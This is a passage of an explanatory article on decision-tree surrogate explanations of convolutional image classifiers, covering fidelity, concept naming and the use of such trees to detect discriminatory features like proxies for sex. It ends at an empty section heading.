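# Decision-tree explanations of convolutional image classifiers and their use for detecting discriminatory features

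## What a decision-tree explanation of an image classifier is

A decision-tree explanation of an image classifier is a short series of yes-or-no questions about a picture, chosen so that the answers lead to the classifier's label as often as possible. The tree may contain only half a dozen questions, such as "is there a wheel?", even if the classifier contains millions of learned numbers. Researchers build these trees to learn what a classifier relies on. Some also hope the trees will expose classifiers that rely on something objectionable, such as a person's sex or skin colour.

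Most research on decision-tree explanations concerns convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the kind of classifier that dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020. Another design, the transformer, has led the field since 2021 (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025, *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture).

### From pixels to a class

A CNN receives a photograph as a grid of numbers. A colour picture 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high contains 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has one value each for red, green and blue. The network's first layer contains a set of filters, which are small blocks of learned numbers called weights. In the example that Li and colleagues work through, each filter measures 5 by 5 by 3, so it has 75 weights. The computer lays a filter over one patch of the picture, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, and adds up the 75 products and a learned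 constant. The sum is high where the patch resembles the filter's pattern. The computer then moves the filter by one pixel and repeats the calculation. A filter of this size fits into the picture at 28 by 28 positions, so each filter produces a 28-by-28 grid of responses, called its feature map.

Each number in a map is an activation, the output of a filter (or of a single artificial neuron) for a given image. The second layer's filters run over the stack of maps from the first layer instead of over the pixels, so they can respond to combinations of simpler patterns. First-layer filters often respond to edges at a certain angle or to pairs of opposing colours, while deeper ones tend to respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters. Many networks shrink the maps between layers by pooling, for instance by keeping only the largest of every four neighbouring values, which makes the output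 less sensitive to small shifts of the object. Finally, a few layers without filters combine the last maps into one score for each class, and the network labels the image with the highest-scoring class.

Training produces the filters without anyone designing them. It adjusts all the weights together, in many small steps, to reduce the network's errors on labelled pictures. The resulting weights work, but they come without an explanation of why the network classifies a picture as it does.

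The weights can be inspected, but it is hard to work out the reasons for a classification from them. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares the task to reconstructing a computer program from its compiled machine code. A weight between two inner layers records only how strongly one filter's output raises or lowers another's, and it means little until one knows what both filters respond to. Influence also travels through several layers, and multiplying the weights along the way can mislead. Voss and colleagues describe a detector of object boundaries that fine texture excites in some settings and inhibits in others. In the multiplied weights the two effects cancel, so texture seems to have no influence. There are also many numbers to interpret, since even a small layer with ten of the filters described above has 760 learned numbers.

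Finding out what a filter responds to is a separate problem. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. They checked whether these things share a subtle visual trait and found that they do not. Researchers call neurons with several unrelated triggers polysemantic. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) presents a method for dividing a polysemantic channel into several channels that each respond to a single concept, meaning something a person can name in an image. According to *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026), a physics paper with a short introduction to CNNs, the difficulty is general because a trained network typically spreads its evidence across many filters and layers.

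After thousands of hours studying individual neurons, Olah and colleagues believe that the typical neuron is understandable, and they have traced how a network builds a car detector from wheel and window detectors. But this work takes enormous labour and explains only small parts of the network in detail. A decision tree leaves out nearly all of that detail and summarises the whole network on a single page.

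### How a program grows a tree

A decision tree classifies an image through a series of questions, called splits. The first split is at the topmost node, the root, and the image follows one of two branches depending on the answer. Each branch leads either to a node with another split or to a leaf, which carries a class label. The depth of the tree is the largest number of splits on any path from root to leaf. Each extra level can double the number of nodes, so a tree of depth five can hold up to 31 splits and a tree of depth ten up to 1,023, and only the first is small enough for a person to take in.

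Programs grow trees from examples, often using CART (Classification and Regression Trees), a greedy method from 1984 that the Python library scikit-learn uses in an optimised form. At the root, the program tries every available question, measures how well each one sorts the examples, and keeps the best. It then repeats the search separately on each branch. It stops splitting a node when the node contains only one class, has too few examples, or is at the maximum depth the user has set.

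"How well" needs a number, and the usual one is Gini impurity, which measures how mixed the classes in a node are. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of each class among the examples at the node, then, in the notation of scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* simplified a little,

H = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + …

H is the chance that two examples drawn at random from the node, with the first put back before the second is drawn, belong to different classes. It is zero when the node holds a single class and 0.5 when it holds two classes in equal numbers. To score a split, the program computes H for each of the two branches and averages the two values, weighting each by the number of examples in its branch. It chooses the split with the lowest average.

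Suppose a network has labelled ten photographs, five "car" and five "dog", and a wheel detector finds a wheel in four of the "car" pictures and none of the "dog" pictures. The impurity at the root is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. When the tree splits on the question "is there a wheel?", four pictures go down the yes branch, all labelled "car", so its impurity is 0. The other six, one "car" and five "dog", go down the no branch, which has an impurity of 1/6 × 5/6 + 5/6 × 1/6, or about 0.278. The weighted average impurity of the two branches is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.278 ≈ 0.167.

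Suppose the program can also choose the question "is there grass?", and grass appears in three of the pictures labelled "dog" and one of those labelled "car". The same arithmetic gives 0.417 for this question, so the program puts the wheel question at the root. If it stops there, it labels each leaf by majority, and the tree classifies pictures with a wheel as "car" and those without one as "dog".

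A greedy program chooses the best split for each node, but the splits together may not form the best tree, and nobody knows a fast general method for finding that tree. The program can also miss some rules entirely. For example, if a network answered "car" exactly when wheel and grass were both present or both absent, then in a balanced set of pictures splitting on either one alone would not lower the impurity, so the program would have no reason to start with either. According to scikit-learn, small variations in the data can also produce a completely different tree, so the root of a single tree may not be the network's main reason for its answers.

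### Fidelity, accuracy and the reach of an explanation

Because the labels in the example came from the network, the result is a surrogate tree, which is a tree trained to reproduce a network's outputs. *Concept Tree* (2019) describes the usual method, which is to train the network on the true labels, run it on the examples, and then train the tree on whatever labels the network produced. The network still does the classifying, and the tree is used only to explain it.

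A decision-tree explanation is judged by its fidelity, the share of images on which the tree and the network give the same label. In the example, they disagree only on the picture that the network labelled "car" although the detector found no wheel, so fidelity is 9/10. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which is the share of labels that are true. If that picture actually shows a dog and the network labelled the other nine correctly, the tree is right on all ten pictures and the network on nine. If it shows a car, but two of the pictures labelled "dog" are also cars with their wheels out of sight, the network is right on eight and the tree on seven. Fidelity is 9/10 in both cases. Fidelity matters for an explanation because the tree should describe what the network does, including its mistakes. A tree that corrects those mistakes is more accurate but describes the network less well. If the mistakes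 fall mainly on one group of people, the tree misdescribes the network in the cases an auditor most needs to examine.

A surrogate tree is also a global explanation, which means it describes how the classifier behaves over all its inputs. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) contrasts global explanations with local ones, which account for a single prediction. Semi-local explanations fall in between and concern what the images of one class have in common. A heat map of the pixels that mattered for one photograph is local. So is LIME, which makes many altered copies of one input, runs the classifier on them, and fits a simple model that holds only near that input, as summarised in *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (Shikuri and Fujisawa, 2025). Someone who suspects discrimination usually wants to know about a pattern across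 many people, and would need a great many local explanations to see one. A global explanation shows the pattern directly but is wrong about some individual pictures.

### From medical tables to photographs

Surrogate trees are older than modern image classifiers. In the 1990s, researchers worked on rule extraction, which means recovering readable rules from trained networks. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) divides their methods into three groups. Decompositional methods derive rules from the individual connections inside the network, pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and learn from its outputs, and the third group combines the two approaches.

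The best-known pedagogical method is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik introduced in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. An ordinary tree learner runs short of examples towards the bottom of the tree, because every split divides the remaining examples. TREPAN can create more, because a trained network can label any input, including made-up ones. It generates new examples that satisfy all the conditions on the path to the current node and has the network label them. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 examples for every split. TREPAN also grows the tree in an unusual order, first expanding the node where it can gain the most fidelity. It estimates this gain by multiplying the share of inputs that reach the node by the share of those on which the tree and network still disagree. Its splits can take the form "at least two of these three conditions hold".

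Craven and Shavlik tried the method on four datasets and compared it with C4.5, a standard program that learns a tree from the true labels without a network. All figures are percentages on examples kept out of training.

| Data | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
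| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

The two measures can differ in practice. On the promoter data (promoters are stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins), the tree's predictions matched the true labels more often than they matched the predictions of the network it was supposed to describe.

These problems were small. The data had between 13 and 64 features, each already a meaningful quantity, and the networks had one hidden layer of at most 40 units. Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2022), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, object that the successes of the period depended on this small scale, and that an ordinary tree trained directly on such data came close to the network anyway. The gap between the network and C4.5 was three points on the voting data, which supports their claim about ordinary trees,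 but more than thirteen on the heart data, which supports it much less. Their broader point, that the approach does not carry over to modern vision networks, is harder to dispute.

A photograph is made of pixels, and a conventional decision tree tests one input at a time, so each split would be a question such as "is the pixel in row 40, column 112 brighter than this threshold?" A pixel that shows part of a car in one photograph would show road if the car were a little further left. A wheel is a pattern over hundreds of pixels that can appear anywhere in the frame, at any size and in any colour, so a tree would need a vast number of single-pixel questions to capture it. Hada and colleagues conclude that such trees are usually too inaccurate to stand in for the network and, with thousands of nodes, would be unreadable anyway. Single-pixel questions would also make discrimination hard to detect,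 because nobody could recognise one as a question about sex.

One response is to change the form of the split, as in the soft decision tree that Frosst and Hinton proposed in 2017, where each node weighs many inputs at once and outputs a probability. Another is to change the tree's inputs to either the network's activations or concepts. If the inputs are activations, a split tests whether a certain filter's output exceeds a threshold. The filters already detect patterns, but somebody still has to establish what each one responds to, with all the difficulties described above. If the inputs are concepts, researchers first train concept detectors, which are small classifiers that use the activations to predict whether, for example, a wheel is present. Chyung, Tsang and Liu (2019), in *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs*, fitted a concept-based tree to the labels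 a network assigned, and in that tree the presence of "wheel" indicates "car".

### Which features are objectionable

A discriminating feature is any feature that helps to separate the classes. The wheel is a harmless example. A discriminatory feature is a protected attribute, such as sex or skin colour, or a stand-in for one, that influences a prediction it should not influence. For example, a network might sort portraits of hospital staff into "doctor" and "nurse". If it labels a man in a white coat "doctor" but a woman in the same coat and pose "nurse" because of her sex, then sex is a discriminatory feature in that network.

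The network may do the same harm without detecting sex itself. Hair length correlates with sex, so a network that treats long hair as evidence for "nurse" will mislabel many women doctors, along with a few long-haired male doctors. Hair length is then a proxy, meaning a feature that correlates with a protected attribute but isn't one. Whether using a proxy is objectionable depends on the task. For example, a network that classifies haircuts can legitimately use hair length.

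A spurious feature often appears with a class in the training data but does not define that class. If most of the dogs in the training pictures wear collars, the network may rely on the collar and label a cat with a collar "dog". This is a defect, but it does not disadvantage anyone because of their sex or skin colour. A feature can be both spurious and a proxy for a protected attribute. For example, long hair is a spurious feature for the class "nurse" and a proxy for sex.

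Gini impurity does not measure whether a question is harmful. If we replace "car" with "nurse", "dog" with "doctor" and "wheel" with "long hair" in the ten-picture example, the impurity still falls from 0.5 to 0.167, so the program would choose the split for the same reason. Only a person who reads the tree and knows what the classifier is for can tell that the question about long hair is harmful and the one about wheels is not.

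Chyung and colleagues suggest that their tree can be "a useful tool for detecting bias" when one of its concepts is a discriminating feature that should not inform the decision. The testable claim is that an objectionable feature the network uses will show up as a split. An auditor of the hospital classifier would then find "long hair?" near the root and ask why it was there. This depends on three conditions, none of which high fidelity guarantees. The detector behind the label must respond to long hair itself, not to something correlated with it, such as the background of the portraits. The feature must be chosen for a split over the other candidate questions, and the auditor must notice it.

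## Trees built on concepts named in advance

The most direct way to get a readable tree is to choose its concepts in advance. Researchers list the concepts, train a detector for each, and let the tree-growing program pick its splits from that list alone. Each split then tests for something people already have a word for, so checking the tree takes no knowledge of neural networks. A hospital's lawyer or nurse could read thirty splits in a few minutes and object to any that should not be there. An auditor who suspects that the hospital classifier relies on hair length can add "long hair" to the list, collect pictures for it, and see whether the program chooses it. Because the concepts stay the same across networks, an auditor can also compare two classifiers, or one classifier before and after a repair.

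All of this depends on where the words come from and on how well the detectors track them.

### Detectors trained on labelled pictures

Chyung and colleagues, whose tree contains the wheel question, use a simple form of the method. They set out to explain ResNet-50, a CNN trained to classify ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Their labelled pictures came from BRODEN, the "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset", which Bau, Zhou and colleagues assembled from five older collections for *Network Dissection* (2017). Most of its labels apply to single pixels, and one pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".

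| BRODEN category | Concepts | Average pictures per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 468 | 38 |
| Objects | 584 | 491 |
| Object parts | 234 | 854 |
| Materials | 32 | 1,703 |
| Textures | 47 | 140 |
| Colours | 11 | 59,250 |

Chyung and colleagues first turned the pixel labels into tags for whole pictures, tagging a picture "wheel" if any of its pixels carried that label. They then ran the pictures through the network and recorded the activations at the end of each of its four main blocks of layers. A block produces too many numbers for a small classifier, so they averaged each feature map over the picture and shortened the result with principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated numbers with a few that keep most of the variation.

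For each concept, Chyung and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the shortened list of numbers. The classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and predicts that the concept is present if the total is above a cut-off. The training set for "wheel" has equal numbers of pictures with and without a wheel. TCAV, a method for measuring how sensitive a prediction is to a chosen concept, uses linear classifiers in a similar way. Chyung and colleagues then shortened the vocabulary by dropping every concept with fewer than 1,000 examples, which left around 200 of the 1,189 they counted in BRODEN, and by discarding every classifier with a validation accuracy below 0.75.

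The classifier to be explained was ResNet-50, with only its last layer retrained to sort Natural Images, a set of 6,899 photographs in eight classes such as airplane, cat and fruit. Each photograph went through the network, and the detectors converted the resulting activations into a row of yes-or-no values for concepts such as wheel, eyebrow and sky. The class the network predicted was added to each row, and CART grew the tree from these rows.

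The third block gave the best detectors, with an average accuracy of 0.844. Guessing would score 0.5 on balanced data, so the activations carry information about the concepts, but the detectors are still wrong about one time in six. Such errors matter more when a concept is rare. If 5 photographs in 100 show a wheel, and the detector is right 84.4 per cent of the time whether or not there is one, it will detect the wheel in about four of those five but also report one in about 15 of the 95 photographs that have none.

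The five most accurate detectors were all for colours, including black, grey and white. "Sky", "building" and "head" also did well. Chyung and colleagues note that concepts with more examples generally gave better detectors, and colours have by far the most. On average, a colour occurs in 59,250 of BRODEN's roughly 60,000 pictures, since a small patch of it is enough, so a detector has few pictures without the colour to learn from. Tested on the whole collection, a detector that always reported the colour as present would nearly always be right. A split on "black" also wouldn't specifically indicate skin colour, because the label covers shoes, tyres and shadows too.

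With only four of the eight classes (flower, dog, car and person), a tree of depth five reached a fidelity of 0.9134, about as high as much deeper trees. With all eight, fidelity rose steeply with depth at first and levelled off only at around ten levels, which is too deep for a readable tree. This suggests that readable trees will be hard to obtain for classifiers with hundreds of classes.

The small tree sensibly classifies a photograph with a wheel as "car" and one with an eyebrow but no wheel as "person". Neither path would worry an auditor, though "eyebrow" may well stand for faces in general.

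Chyung and colleagues propose that such trees can reveal bias but do not test this. They did not train a network with a known bias or ask anyone to look for one. Their experiments show that a short tree built on familiar words can reproduce a network's outputs on an easy problem, which is necessary for the proposal to work but far from sufficient.

### One name for each filter

The detectors of Chyung and colleagues combine evidence from a whole layer. In *Visualizing Surrogate Decision Trees of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Jia, Lin and colleagues present CNN2DT, a system in which they name individual filters instead. They first split the network into a feature extractor, which turns pixels into activations, and a classifier, which turns those activations into a class. They fit the surrogate tree only to the classifier, so the tree takes activations as inputs and can stay much smaller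 than a tree over pixels.

Such a tree is still hard to read when its neurons have no names. One node in the presentation by Jia and colleagues has the split "Neuron (28) <= 46.5589" and holds 71 pictures, 35 from one class, 24 from another and 12 from five others. Jia and colleagues replace the neuron's number with a word using Network Dissection, the method for which Bau and colleagues built BRODEN.

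Network Dissection runs every BRODEN picture through the network and treats each filter as if its job were to outline a concept. For each filter it finds the level that the activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions across the dataset. It enlarges the feature map to the size of the picture and marks the area above that level. It then compares the marked area with the pixels labelled "eye", "muzzle", "ear" and so on, using a score called intersection over union:

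IoU = (pixels in both areas) / (pixels in at least one of the areas)

Both counts cover all the pictures with labels of the relevant category. Each filter is named after the concept with the highest score, and Bau and colleagues count it as a detector for that concept if the score is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since an overlap of eight pixels is enough when the marked area and the labelled eyes cover 100 pixels each. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds gave much the same comparisons between networks, so the choice matters little for that purpose. But a reader of a tree needs each name to be right.

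Bau and colleagues checked the names against human judgement. They showed raters 15 pictures per filter, with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. The filters came from AlexNet, an early CNN, trained to recognise places. In its last convolutional layer, 194 of the 256 filters had a meaning that raters could agree on. Among those, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic names, compared with 91 per cent of names that people had written. So about 138 of the 256 filters had an automatic name that raters accepted. In the first layer, raters accepted only 37 per cent of the automatic names, because BRODEN has few words for the simple patterns those filters detect.

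Another of their experiments gives some support to naming filters one at a time. When they replaced the outputs of the 256 filters with random mixtures that preserved all the information, the number of distinct concepts they could match to a single output fell by 80 per cent. Individual filters therefore seem to match nameable concepts far better than random combinations do. However, Chyung and colleagues use learned combinations rather than random ones, and they cite earlier work showing that a network may need several filters together to encode one concept.

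Jia and colleagues tried CNN2DT on VGG16, another CNN, which classified small photographs from the ten-class CIFAR-10 set with 89.5 per cent accuracy. The surrogate tree's fidelity was 75 per cent, so for one picture in four the tree gives a different label from the network's, and its path cannot explain the network's decision. An interactive display shows how pictures move through the tree and which neurons have related meanings. This helps a user explore a large tree but cannot raise its fidelity. Jia and colleagues also list two other limitations, which are the system's dependence on the labelled database and the presence of neurons that have several meanings or none that a person can interpret.

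### What a fixed list leaves out

The dependence on the database is a serious problem. Dadvar, Golab and Srivastava (2023), in *POEM*, could not get the code for CNN2DT, so they wrote their own version and applied it to two networks, one that sorted photographs into kitchens, bedrooms and living rooms, and one that distinguished coffee shops from restaurants. They counted a concept as relevant if it was present in at least one of the photographs to which the system had attributed it. Even by this lenient standard, only 63 per cent of the concepts were relevant for the first network and 77 per cent for the second. The system reported buses in photographs of rooms. It also reported toilets in photographs of cafés, some of which showed a cup of coffee. Dadvar and colleagues suggest that the same filters respond to cups and to toilet bowls with water in them.

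The usual measures of fit do not catch such mistakes. In the first test, the rules from the rebuilt CNN2DT agreed with the network on an average of 94 per cent of the photographs they covered. The trees in POEM, Dadvar and colleagues' own system, used more sensible concepts but agreed on 91 per cent. A tree learner needs only a feature that separates the classes, whatever that feature is called. In an audit, a wrong name could hide a discriminatory feature. If a filter in the hospital classifier responded to long hair but its best match in the database was "curtain", a reader would see a seemingly harmless question about curtains.

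POEM avoids irrelevant labels such as "bus" by applying a segmentation program to the photographs under study, so that each filter can only be named after something that appears in them. It also requires the concept to lie where the filter contributed to the prediction, which is a first check on whether the network uses the named concept. However, the segmentation program learned its concepts from BRODEN, so the range of possible labels is no wider than before.

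A concept missing from the list is harder to notice than a wrong one. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a filter can match an understandable concept and still score badly because BRODEN lacks that concept. The concepts must also be specific enough. A list with "hair" but not "long hair" would be nearly useless for the hospital classifier, since almost all the staff have hair, and the program would use whatever other concepts happened to separate the pictures.

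Requiring a minimum number of examples per concept shortens the list further, and affects some kinds of concept more than others. BRODEN's 468 scenes have 38 pictures each on average, so at most 17 of them can meet the 1,000-example minimum that Chyung and colleagues apply. An auditor might have good reason to ask about a headscarf or a wheelchair, but each would need 1,000 labelled pictures before the tree could test for it. A lower minimum would admit more concepts, but their detectors would be less reliable.

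### Names supplied by language models

Much recent work replaces the hand-labelled database with models trained on text and images. In a common setup, a language model lists concepts for the task, and CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, scores how well each concept fits an image. A user can then add a new concept, such as "headscarf", in a few seconds.

Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, use this arrangement to explain an existing CNN without altering it. For each class, a language model proposes phrases such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for a cat, and automatic rules reduce them to 25. CLIP scores every phrase at every position on a grid, with a small red circle drawn on the picture to mark the position. The scores form a table S with one row per position and one column per phrase. The network's activations at the same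 positions form a second table, A. The method then searches for a table W, without negative entries, that makes

A ≈ S Wᵀ

as accurate as possible. Each column of W is a pattern of activations that goes with one phrase. For a new picture, the method keeps W fixed and works out how strongly each named pattern is present in the network's activations.

Akash and colleagues checked the result by adding the most important concepts back one at a time and measuring how well the network's prediction recovered. On 500 ImageNet classes, their method scored 0.973, ahead of three methods that use unnamed patterns. When they instead removed concepts and measured how much the prediction worsened, their method scored 0.902, against 0.939 for the best of the other three. Using named patterns therefore did little harm to performance on these measures. Akash and colleagues do not build a tree, but a tree learner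 could take the strengths of their named patterns as inputs.

Other researchers build trees this way, but mostly to make decisions instead of explaining a network already in use. In *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a robot uses such a tree to choose its next action. A language model lists relevant conditions, such as whether a door is open, and a vision-language model (one that takes both pictures and text) marks each condition as true or false in the training pictures. A small layer learns to reproduce those marks, and an ordinary decision tree with one concept per split selects the action. If the robot makes a mistake because a concept value is wrong, a person can correct that value and get a new decision without retraining anything. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) describes an image classifier that arranges the classes in a hierarchy based on CLIP and assigns concepts from a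 language model to its nodes. Fidelity is not a concern when the tree itself makes the decision, but such a tree does not help an auditor who has to examine someone else's CNN.

Using a vision-language model to answer the questions also introduces that model's errors. Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues (2026) measured these errors in *MYOPIA*. A language model wrote trees of questions for four image collections, a person corrected them, and three vision-language models then classified images by answering one question at a time. *Decomposing Visual Classification* (2025) describes one such tree, for German traffic signs, with 65 nodes and up to 16 levels. In all 12 combinations of collection and model, classifying question by question was less accurate than asking the model for the class directly. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.9 to 76.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 91.5 to 34.6 per cent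 on handwritten digits.

Mesabah and colleagues traced part of the loss to perception. They had each model answer the tree's questions first with the name of the class but no picture, then with the picture but no name. Accuracy was 9.5 to 13.8 points higher with the name. A model may associate deer with antlers but fail to detect them in a photograph, and one such error in a tree permanently rules out the right class. The three models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the exact figures are probably out of date. Even so, a plausible list of concepts in a surrogate tree is not evidence that the answers about a given picture are correct.

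*CLIP-QDA* (2023) modestly supports Chyung and colleagues' hope that named concepts can reveal bias. It includes a small test with a classifier built on CLIP's concept scores. In a colour-biased set of cats, dogs and cars, the concepts "Black" and "White" became much more important than in the unbiased set, and the classifier labelled a white cat "car". However, the experimenters had planted the bias themselves, the vocabulary contained exactly the words needed, and the explanation was a ranking of concepts rather than a tree.

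*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) studies a classifier that scores a picture on a list of concepts and then computes the class from those scores alone. The classifier sorted 20,792 pictures of people into 200 activities, such as frying and pedalling. GPT-3 generated the concepts from neutral prompts, and 1,976 remained after filtering. To find out which concepts revealed a person's sex, Tong and colleagues trained the same kind of model to predict it. "Necktie" and "surgeon" were among the strongest signs of a man, and "blouse" and "nurse" among the strongest signs of a woman. A list generated from neutral prompts can therefore contain the proxies for sex that an auditor is looking for.

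But the top ten for men also included "clay" and "a mat", and the top ten for women included "a mixer" and "a goal". A reader removing questions about sex would leave these in. Tong and colleagues removed the most biased concepts and retrained the classifier, but it became no fairer. They suspect that the scores for the remaining concepts conveyed the same information. Switching the concepts off without retraining reduced their measure of bias, about 8 per cent, by at most half a percentage point.

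Their classifier adds up hundreds of finely graded scores, 332 of them for one picture of someone frying food, and weak hints of a person's sex can accumulate across them. A tree of depth five uses at most five answers per picture, so far fewer of these hints can accumulate. For the same reason, a small tree may be unable to reproduce a network that combines hundreds of faint cues.

Language models make longer lists of concepts easier to write, but the list still has to be written before looking at what the network learned. If a hospital photographed its nurses in front of a green wall and its doctors in front of a white one, a list based on the words "nurse" and "doctor" would include the wall only by chance. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, object that even methods described as "open-vocabulary" typically rely on a static set of concepts, often one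 that a language model derived from the class names alone. They instead have a model write a free-form caption for each picture, train a classifier on the captions, and extract the concepts afterwards.

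## Trees built on concepts found in the images

A list of concepts written in advance will probably omit the green wall behind the hospital's nurses. But if the network uses the wall as evidence for "nurse", the wall must cause some distinctive activations, and a program can find these even if nobody has identified their cause. Several groups of researchers therefore first look for recurring patterns in the network's activations or in the image regions that affect its output. They build a tree or a set of rules on these patterns, then work out what each pattern depicts.

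This order lets an auditor find a feature that they did not suspect. It also avoids having to collect example pictures for every concept. *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, by Bianchi, Campi and colleagues, describes this requirement as a limit on methods that need hand-defined concepts. However, the patterns usually come as groups of image patches, and somebody has to work out what the patches have in common.

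### A tree for one picture and its neighbours

Elshawi, Sherif and Sakr (2021), in *Towards Automated Concept-based Decision Tree Explanations for CNNs*, present a method called ACDTE that explains the label of a single photograph. They tried it on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise types of scene. The method has five steps:

1. Draw 1,000 pictures at random from ADE20K, a collection of scene photographs, and keep the 100 whose activations are most similar to those of the photograph to be explained.
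2. Cut each of the 100 pictures into regions, such as a bed or a stretch of sea, with a segmentation program called DeepLabv3+.
3. Enlarge each region to the size of a full picture, run it through the network, and group regions with similar activations by k-means clustering, which sorts points into a chosen number of groups around common centres. Discard groups that are very small or come from only a few pictures. Each remaining group counts as a concept.
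4. For each concept, train a small classifier to tell its regions from those in the other groups.
5. Run these detectors on the 100 pictures, and grow a decision tree that predicts the network's labels from the detectors' answers.

In one example, the network labelled a photograph "coast", and the tree gave the same label because the detectors found both "mountain" and "sea". The program also searches the tree for the path to a different label that changes the fewest answers. Without the sea, the tree would have labelled the photograph "snowy mountain" if it showed trees and "highway" if it did not. For a nurse's portrait, changing the answer about long hair might lead to "doctor", which is close to what an auditor wants to know. However, the alternative label comes from the decision tree, and Elshawi and colleagues did not rerun the network on the photograph with the sea removed.

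The tree is a local explanation because it describes the network's behavior only on pictures similar to the one under study. Comparing the trees for many pictures of nurses would be difficult, since each tree could use different concepts.

Elshawi and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 photographs of 30 types of scene. Trees of depth ten had a fidelity of 0.87, measured by F1 score rather than the share of matching labels. Each tree was tested on the same 100 pictures used to grow it and could have up to 1,024 leaves, so a high score is unsurprising. The trees also gave the network's label for 91 per cent of the photographs being explained, which were not used to grow them. This is better evidence, but similar pictures often share a label, so a tree could do well by giving most of them the same one. The concepts do contribute something, since removing the ten most tightly grouped ones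 lowered the trees' accuracy on their own 100 pictures from 92.4 to 75.3 per cent.

They also asked 30 people to choose, from four concepts, the one that contributed most to a label such as "street". On average, 85 per cent chose the concept that ACDTE ranked first. But the other three concepts were random, and anyone who knows what a street looks like could pick out the road without learning anything about the network. The result shows that the concepts look sensible, which is weak support for using the method in an audit, because an audit aims to find concepts that do not look sensible.

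The segmentation program also limits what ACDTE can discover, because it draws the regions without reference to the network. In *What do You Mean?*, Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021) ran a closely related program, DeepLabv3, on photographs of pedestrians. It marked each person as one region and the background as another, although a classifier of men and women probably uses smaller details such as hair length or face shape. With regions like these, long hair could not become a separate concept. The clustering might still separate long-haired from short-haired people, but a reader would see two groups of whole figures and have to guess whether they differed in hair, clothing or something else.

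### Splitting activations into a few directions

Mutahar and Miller (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, do without a segmentation program. Their method, TreeICE, finds concepts in the activations themselves by non-negative matrix factorisation. Like Akash and colleagues, they approximate the table of activations, A, by the product of two smaller tables, but they do not fill one of the two with scores for listed phrases. The program works out both from the activations alone, without a negative entry in either:

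A ≈ S D

Each row of D is a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of filter outputs, and serves as a concept. Each row of S shows how strongly each concept is present at one position. The user chooses the number of concepts.

Suppose a layer has only three filters, which output 4, 2 and 6 at some position. If the two directions in D are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 2), then

(4, 2, 6) = 2 × (2, 1, 0) + 3 × (0, 0, 2)

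and the position scores 2 on one concept and 3 on the other. Because nothing can be negative, concepts can only add to each other and never cancel, so a direction tends to match something that is visibly there. Factorisation also allows a position to score on several concepts at once, while k-means puts each region in a single group.

For a new picture, the program keeps D fixed, computes S, and averages each concept's scores over all positions. This reduces the picture to a short list of numbers, and CART grows a tree whose splits test whether a number exceeds a threshold. The method needs no separate detectors, which removes a step that Mutahar and Miller criticise in ACDTE. However, because of the averaging, a small feature can score lower than a large one even if the network responds to it strongly, so a threshold partly reflects how much of the picture the feature fills.

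In one example, Mutahar and Miller used four bird species and 15 concepts. The tree's root tests whether the picture is similar to "Concept 9", which is illustrated by five high-scoring photographs with an area highlighted in each. Mutahar and Miller describe the concept as a yellow body. The test picture shows a yellow bird, so it follows the "similar" branch and, after further splits, ends at "Canada Warbler". The same tree applies to every picture of the four species, so it is a global explanation, unlike ACDTE's. An auditor could build such a tree for "doctor" and "nurse" and look through the illustrated concepts for hair, skin or a wall.

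Mutahar and Miller compared the tree with ICE, the method they had adapted. ICE extracts concepts in the same way but combines their scores in a weighted sum, using weights derived from the network's own. Averaged over tests with 4 to 14 species and 5 to 30 concepts, fidelity was 78.7 per cent for the tree and 88.9 per cent for ICE. Both used the same kind of concepts, so most of the gap must come from replacing the weighted sum with a series of thresholds. The tree did better only when there were few concepts. With five, ICE's fidelity sometimes fell to 20 per cent or less, while the tree's stayed above 50 per cent.

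People nevertheless found the tree easier to use. Mutahar and Miller gave 70 online participants either the trees or the linear explanations and asked them to predict the network's label for six pictures, choosing from four species each time. The group with trees was right 74.7 per cent of the time and the other group 62.8 per cent, a statistically significant difference. The tree group was also more confident but did not report significantly greater trust in the system. Participants had to match a bird to the illustrated patches, so they could succeed without naming any concept or judging whether the network ought to use it.

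### Rules instead of a tree

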